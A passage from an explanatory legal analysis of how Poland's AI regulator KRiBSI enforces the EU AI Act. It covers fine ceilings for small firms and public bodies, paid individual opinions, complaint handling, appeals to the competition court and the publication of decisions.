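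The lower ceiling for small and medium-sized firms comes from Article 99(6) of the AI Act. Chapter 8 of the Polish Act, which covers fines, has no separate rule for these firms. Article 99(1) of the AI Act also requires penalties to take account of small firms' interests and economic viability, so KRiBSI should not treat the lower ceiling as the normal fine.

The ceiling rises sharply once a firm is too large to qualify as small or medium-sized. In the 3% tier, a medium-sized firm with a turnover of €50 million can be fined at most €1.5 million, while a larger firm with the same turnover can be fined up to €15 million. A start-up with no turnover appears to have a ceiling of zero, since a percentage of zero is lower than the fixed amount, but KRiBSI could still order it to stop.

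KRiBSI will probably use the EU definition of a small or medium-sized firm, which covers firms with fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. It usually counts staff and turnover across linked companies, so a ten-person subsidiary of a multinational would not qualify.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would extend the lower ceiling to "small mid-caps", which are firms too large to count as small or medium-sized but with fewer than 750 staff and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. For a firm with 600 staff and a turnover of €120 million, the maximum fine in the 3% tier would fall from €15 million to €3.6 million. The change would apply in Poland as soon as it took effect in EU law, without an amendment to the Polish Act.

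### An answer from KRiBSI for PLN 150

A firm of any size that is unsure about the rules can ask KRiBSI for an individual opinion, as can anyone planning something that would bring them under the AI Act. These opinions are most useful to those who cannot afford much legal advice.

Suppose a start-up sells software that measures how fast call-centre workers speak and wants to know whether this counts as assessing their emotions. It pays PLN 150 to apply, describes the facts in full and gives its own view of the law. Each application can cover only one issue, and the firm must wait 30 days before filing another.

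KRiBSI has 30 days to issue an opinion, or 60 in particularly complicated cases. If it misses the deadline, the law treats it as having agreed with the applicant, and the firm gets its money back. If illness or vacancies left KRiBSI without a quorum, applications might be approved by default without anyone examining them, unless its staff could issue the opinions.

An opinion binds KRiBSI and any other Polish authority it consulted on the case. KRiBSI can change or withdraw an opinion, for example after a court ruling or new guidance from the European Commission, but a firm that followed it before then must not suffer for doing so. KRiBSI cannot change an opinion that has had, or may have, irreversible effects. It publishes its opinions without names or trade secrets, so other firms can learn from them, but an opinion protects only the applicant.

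A firm cannot use an opinion to avoid a case that is already open. It must declare that the facts are not before another authority or a court, and a false declaration leaves the opinion without effect. Firms leaving a regulatory sandbox can request an opinion free of charge and get an answer within 14 days, but for them silence does not count as agreement.

The protection is less certain to hold up under EU law. In the 2013 *Schenker* case, the EU Court of Justice held that companies could not escape a competition fine by relying on a national authority's mistaken view that their conduct was lawful. A court might apply the same reasoning to the AI Act, especially if KRiBSI had approved a banned practice merely by staying silent. A fully reasoned opinion would be much stronger evidence that the firm acted in good faith.

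### Can KRiBSI fine a city hall?

Article 99(8) of the AI Act requires each member state to set rules on how far authorities can fine its public bodies. Chapter 8 of the Polish Act neither caps these fines nor exempts public bodies from them. The "public authorities" excluded by Article 3 of the Polish Act are the foreign authorities and international organisations covered by Article 2(4) of the AI Act, not Polish offices.

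A city that launches a chatbot under its own name without telling residents they are talking to a machine could apparently be fined up to €15 million, or about PLN 63 million. The percentages apply only to undertakings, so the fixed ceiling would apply to the city. A small company owned by the city could also face the higher ceiling, because the EU definition of a small firm generally excludes companies in which public bodies control at least 25%.

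Poland's 2018 data protection act sets much lower caps on fines, at PLN 100,000 for most public bodies and PLN 10,000 for public cultural institutions. If the chatbot also mishandled residents' data, the data protection authority could fine the city at most PLN 100,000. KRiBSI's maximum fine for the missing notice would be about 630 times as high.

The government's memorandum does not explain the difference. It says that fines should be possible in both the private and the public sector because the AI Act protects individual rights, the rule of law and democracy. It compares this power to the GDPR and the 2018 act without mentioning the cap. In the consultation, nobody commenting on the fines chapter asked for a cap on public bodies; the comments dealt with matters such as deadlines, exchange rates and who keeps the money. The technology industry chamber, PIIT, had asked in its *Stanowisko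 do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2025) for the law to state that it applies to public and private bodies. The enacted text instead refers to the AI Act's list of who is covered.

KRiBSI can argue that Poland has chosen full liability for public bodies. Article 104 lets KRiBSI fine any "entity" obliged to comply with the AI Act, and a public authority can be a deployer under that act. The memorandum confirms that the government intended this, and parliament could have copied the cap from the 2018 act if it had wanted one.

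A city could reply that Poland has not made the choice that Article 99(8) of the AI Act requires. Article 104 of the Polish act refers to the conditions in Chapter XII of the AI Act, which refers the question of public bodies back to national law, so neither law specifies to what extent they can be fined. The AI Act requires member states to regulate fines on public bodies ("shall"), which the GDPR only permits ("may"). The city could argue that without an express rule, KRiBSI has no clear basis for fining it.

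KRiBSI's reading is stronger, because a rule that covers every entity also covers public ones. But the city's argument is serious enough that the first large fine on a public body would probably end up in court. Other countries have avoided this uncertainty in data protection law. Germany generally exempts its public authorities from fines, and Ireland caps fines at €1 million for public bodies that do not act as businesses.

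A cap also has a practical reason behind it, since a fine on a ministry mostly moves money within the state budget, while a fine on a city moves money from local services to central government. KRiBSI can take this into account when it sets the amount. Ordering a public body to change the system and publishing the decision may do more good than a large fine.

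## What can a person who complains expect, and who can go to court?

Anyone who thinks a firm or public body has broken the AI Act can complain to KRiBSI, but complainants have no clear way to make it act and no right to appeal against its decision. A firm fined by KRiBSI can take its case through up to three courts.

### Who can complain?

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has breached the regulation can complain. Article 59 of the Polish Act, as printed in Dziennik Ustaw, sets out how. Complainants describe the system, the main facts and their reasons for suspecting a breach, and they can add evidence they have gathered themselves. They file online, or on paper if they cannot file online.

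People who complain do not have to show that the system harmed them. A worker could complain about a call centre that scores moods, and so could a trade union, a campaign group or a rival call centre. Complainants need to name the company only if they can identify it, which helps when the complaint is about an anonymous "undressing" app.

Article 59 does not require a complaint to include the complainant's name, so it is unclear whether KRiBSI must accept anonymous complaints. An anonymous tip could still lead to an inspection.

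Workers may know too little about a system to complain about it. The trade union NSZZ raised this problem in Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Tabela uwag do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji (UC71)*. The AI Act requires employers to tell workers about high-risk systems, and the union wanted this notice to include the system's name, how it works and how it affects pay and conditions. The ministry replied that it would consider the high-risk rules later and that access to algorithms was a matter for labour law. Under the enacted Article 59, a worker who doesn't know the software's name can describe it instead.

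### The first complaints

The first people to complain did so before Article 59 took effect, but they could rely directly on Article 85 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. On 2 November, the home page of Komisja Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa Sztucznej Inteligencji had a menu link for complaints but did not show how many the commission had received or what they were about.

KRiBSI must keep a register of complaints, but the Act does not require it to publish the register. The chair's annual report to the Sejm, due by 31 March, must give the number of individual opinions and decisions, but the Act does not mention the number of complaints. If the report leaves that number out, journalists and campaign groups could request it under Poland's freedom of information law.

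### Does KRiBSI have to reply?

The Act sets no deadline for examining a complaint and does not require KRiBSI to tell the complainant what it did. The six-month limit on infringement proceedings starts only when the firm receives the order opening the case, so it does not limit how long a complaint can wait before then.

An early 2025 draft would have required KRiBSI to tell complainants when it received the complaint, opened proceedings and closed them. Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich (2025), the Commissioner for Human Rights, objected that these rights to information were too limited. The enacted Act includes none of these rights.

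The Code of Administrative Procedure probably does not fill the gap. The Act applies the Code to infringement proceedings, which a complaint alone does not open. The Code's general rules on complaints from the public require an answer within a month, but they cover the work of public authorities, not a private company's software. The government states in its memorandum in the Sejm papers that a complaint under the AI Act is not the same as a complaint in Polish administrative law. As the Commissioner pointed out, someone complaining about AI is therefore worse off than someone making an ordinary complaint about an official.

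A complainant who hears nothing could complain about KRiBSI itself under the Code's general rules. They should get an answer within a month, but the complaint would not force KRiBSI to open a case, and it is unclear who would examine a complaint about an independent regulator.

KRiBSI could solve much of this problem without a change in the law. Article 85 of the AI Act requires authorities to take complaints into account and handle them under dedicated procedures. KRiBSI could adopt a procedure that requires it to confirm receipt, set itself a deadline and report the result without revealing trade secrets.

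### Can a complainant go to court?

Complainants are not parties to infringement proceedings, so they have no right to see the file. They cannot appeal either, because the new Article 479[88f] of the Code of Civil Procedure allows only KRiBSI and the party it investigated to take part in proceedings before the competition court.

This matters most in a settlement, because a firm that accepts one gives up its right to appeal. If KRiBSI settled with the call centre without fining it, the workers could not challenge the settlement and the company would have no reason to, so a court would probably never examine it.

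It is also hard to challenge KRiBSI for doing nothing. Under Article 58, KRiBSI "opens" proceedings if it finds, while examining a complaint, that a breach may have occurred. The wording suggests a duty, although the memorandum describes it as a power. The Code of Administrative Procedure reserves its remedy against delay for parties. Administrative courts hear cases about inaction, but usually only if the authority owed the applicant a decision or some other formal act.

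A complainant could argue that Article 85 creates a personal right to have a complaint handled, and that the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees a court remedy for that right. The Polish Act does not rule this out, and Article 43 provides for KRiBSI to appear before administrative courts in some cases. The argument's weakness is that Article 85 mentions no court remedy against the authority, whereas the GDPR expressly provides one.

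Under the GDPR, people can go to court if the data protection authority does not handle their complaint, or does not tell them about its progress or outcome within three months. In Poland, they are also parties to the case and can challenge the authority's decision in an administrative court. The call centre's mood scores are personal data, so a worker could complain to both authorities and have enforceable rights in at least one case.

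One reason to treat the two differently is that a data protection complaint concerns the complainant's own data, while anyone can complain under the AI Act. If every complainant were a party, a company could use a complaint to see a competitor's file. But this is only an argument against giving every complainant full rights. Poland could have given those rights to people the system directly affected and kept a simple right to a reply for everyone else.

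The Commissioner for Human Rights (Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich) asked the ministry to settle the complainant's status and then consider granting rights to match it, such as access to the file, an appeal and information about legal remedies. The Commissioner also asked whether a decision by KRiBSI should make it easier to claim compensation. The Act has no such provision, and the memorandum's commentary on this chapter does not explain why complainants are not parties to the proceedings.

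Workers who want compensation must therefore sue under ordinary civil law. A decision against the call centre would be useful evidence. Article 18 also lets KRiBSI give its view to a court hearing an AI case if doing so is in the public interest.

### The advisory council and other routes

A person who complains can reach KRiBSI indirectly through the Social Council for Artificial Intelligence. Under Article 46, the Council receives requests to open infringement proceedings and passes them to KRiBSI's chair. Trade unions, human rights groups and the Commissioner for Human Rights can all propose candidates for the Council, so some members may be sympathetic to a complaint that KRiBSI has ignored.

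The advertising industry group IAB Polska wanted to remove this power because the Council is only an advisory body. Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji kept it, replying that members may have specialist knowledge of how AI systems work. The wording does not specify whether the Council must pass on every request from the public or can choose which ones to support.

It is also unclear whether KRiBSI must open a case when the Council asks. Article 58 suggests it must. But the financial supervisor's office argued during the consultation that such requests are not formal applications, because they do not come from a party, and that KRiBSI should treat them as information for a case it opens on its own initiative. The ministry kept the wording without settling the point. In any event, KRiBSI was still recruiting the Council's first members on 2 November.

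Civil society organisations may have a more direct route. The Code of Administrative Procedure lets them ask an authority to open a case, or to let them join one with a party's rights, if this fits their aims and serves the public interest. KRiBSI could object that the Act has its own definition of a party, but an organisation could reply that the Code gives it a party's rights without making it a party. Even if KRiBSI accepted that argument, the organisation would probably have to drop out when the case reached the competition court.

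The Commissioner for Human Rights is in a stronger position because the law on that office allows the Commissioner to join both administrative and civil cases. Writing to the Commissioner may be the most useful next step for a worker who has made a serious complaint and received no reply.

### How does a firm appeal?

A firm sends its appeal to KRiBSI, which passes it to the competition court with the case file. The deadline runs from the day the firm receives the decision or order.

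| What the firm challenges | Deadline | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| A decision finding a breach, an urgent order to stop using or withdraw a system, or a fine | One month | PLN 1,000 |
| A warning, an order to inform affected people, or a refusal to defer a fine or allow instalments | One week | PLN 500 |

The appeal must set out the firm's objections, its evidence and the change it wants. The fee does not depend on the size of the fine, so challenging a fine of PLN 100 million costs PLN 1,000 plus lawyers' fees.

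The breach and the fine come in separate decisions, so a firm may need to appeal twice. If the call centre waited for the fine before going to court, the finding that it broke the law might already be final, and it could then contest only the amount.

The technology industry chamber PIIT (2024) objected that the first draft gave firms no way to challenge warnings, inspection recommendations or individual opinions. The enacted Act lets firms challenge warnings but not the other two. The lack of a challenge matters less for recommendations, because a firm can ignore one it considers wrong and defend itself if KRiBSI opens proceedings.

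If KRiBSI agrees with a firm's appeal, it has 14 days from receiving it to change or withdraw its decision. Its members must vote on this, so the lack of a quorum could prevent KRiBSI from using the quickest way to correct a mistake. The firm can also appeal against the new decision.

Otherwise, the court decides. It can dismiss the appeal, or it can set aside or change the decision and rule on the merits, for example by replacing a fine of PLN 10 million with one of PLN 2 million. If the firm wins, the court must also state whether KRiBSI acted without a legal basis or in gross breach of the law. A finding that it did could help the firm claim damages from the state.

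Either side can then appeal to the Warsaw Court of Appeal and, after that, bring a cassation appeal on points of law to the Supreme Court. Each appeal costs another PLN 1,000. The Act removes the usual minimum value for a cassation appeal, so even a case over a small fine can go to the Supreme Court, although the court can decline to hear it.

### Why a civil court?

The competition court is a civil court, but it already hears appeals against the competition, energy, telecoms and rail regulators. Appeals against most other Polish authorities, including the data protection authority, go to the administrative courts.

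The main argument for the civil court is that it can decide the whole case afresh. Administrative courts mostly check whether a decision was lawful, work from the authority's file and send a flawed decision back. The competition court can hear witnesses and technical experts and set the fine itself, which is an advantage because the law gives only maximum fines. A full rehearing also helps satisfy the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires thorough court review when a regulator imposes a punitive fine.

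One disadvantage is that two court systems can judge the same conduct. If KRiBSI and the data protection authority both fined the call centre, a civil court would hear the appeal against KRiBSI's fine and an administrative court would hear the other, and the two courts could disagree about what the software did. Another disadvantage is that if KRiBSI breaks procedural rules, a court that rehears the case may see less need to set the decision aside for that reason, so a firm could prove that KRiBSI treated it unfairly and still have to pay the fine.

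Complainants cannot join the case, but the choice of a civil court does not explain why. In energy cases, the same court must admit anyone whose rights or duties depend on the outcome, and Parliament could have copied that rule for AI cases. The civil court is probably the better choice for reviewing fines, and the energy rule would have removed much of its disadvantage for people harmed by an AI system.

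### What does an appeal suspend?

An appeal postpones the fine. In its memorandum, the government justifies this as protecting the firm from excessive hardship before the court has ruled. Because the case may take years and an appeal is cheap, a firm facing a large fine has a strong incentive to appeal. This also gives KRiBSI a reason to offer settlements.

Under Article 67, an appeal suspends a decision only as far as it concerns the fine, so it does not appear to suspend an order to remedy the effects of a breach. But Article 108 lets KRiBSI make a decision immediately enforceable, which would be unnecessary if every such order already took effect at once.

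The Code of Administrative Procedure offers a way to reconcile the two articles, because it normally prevents an authority from enforcing a decision until the time for an appeal has passed. On this reading, KRiBSI must wait a month before enforcing an order, whether or not the firm appeals, unless it makes the order immediately enforceable. When it does so, it must consider harm to life, health, safety or fundamental rights that it has found or considers highly likely.

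The firm's own deadline is 14 days, so it loses the credit for timely compliance if it waits for the month to pass. The call centre's safest course would be to switch off the scoring and appeal at the same time.

The new court rules do not expressly let the competition court suspend an order during an appeal, although it can do so in energy cases. A start-up could therefore lose its only product to an urgent order and go out of business before winning in court two years later. The start-up could ask for an interim measure under the general rules of civil procedure, but it is uncertain whether the court would apply those rules to KRiBSI's orders.

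Warnings raise a similar problem because the Act does not suspend them while the court considers a challenge. Once the 21 days for compliance have passed, KRiBSI could announce that a firm has ignored a warning, and the court could later set that warning aside.

### Which decisions does KRiBSI publish?

Under Article 66, KRiBSI publishes its decisions on its public information page after removing trade secrets and other protected information. It does not have to wait for an appeal, but it must state whether each decision is final. According to the memorandum in the Sejm papers, publication should help other firms avoid similar breaches.

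The separate list of systems that have led to a fine describes each system and the rules its operator broke. It also includes decisions against the same operator by AI authorities in other EU countries. The Act does not set a date for removing an entry or expressly require KRiBSI to delete one if the firm wins its appeal. KRiBSI should delete the entry in that case, because otherwise the firm could remain on a public list of offenders after a court has ruled in its favour.

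These pages may be the only way for complainants to learn what happened. Article 66 covers settlement decisions as well as fines, so the call centre's workers could find out that KRiBSI had settled with their employer. It does not cover inspection recommendations or a choice not to open a case, so a worker whose complaint ended in either way would find nothing there.
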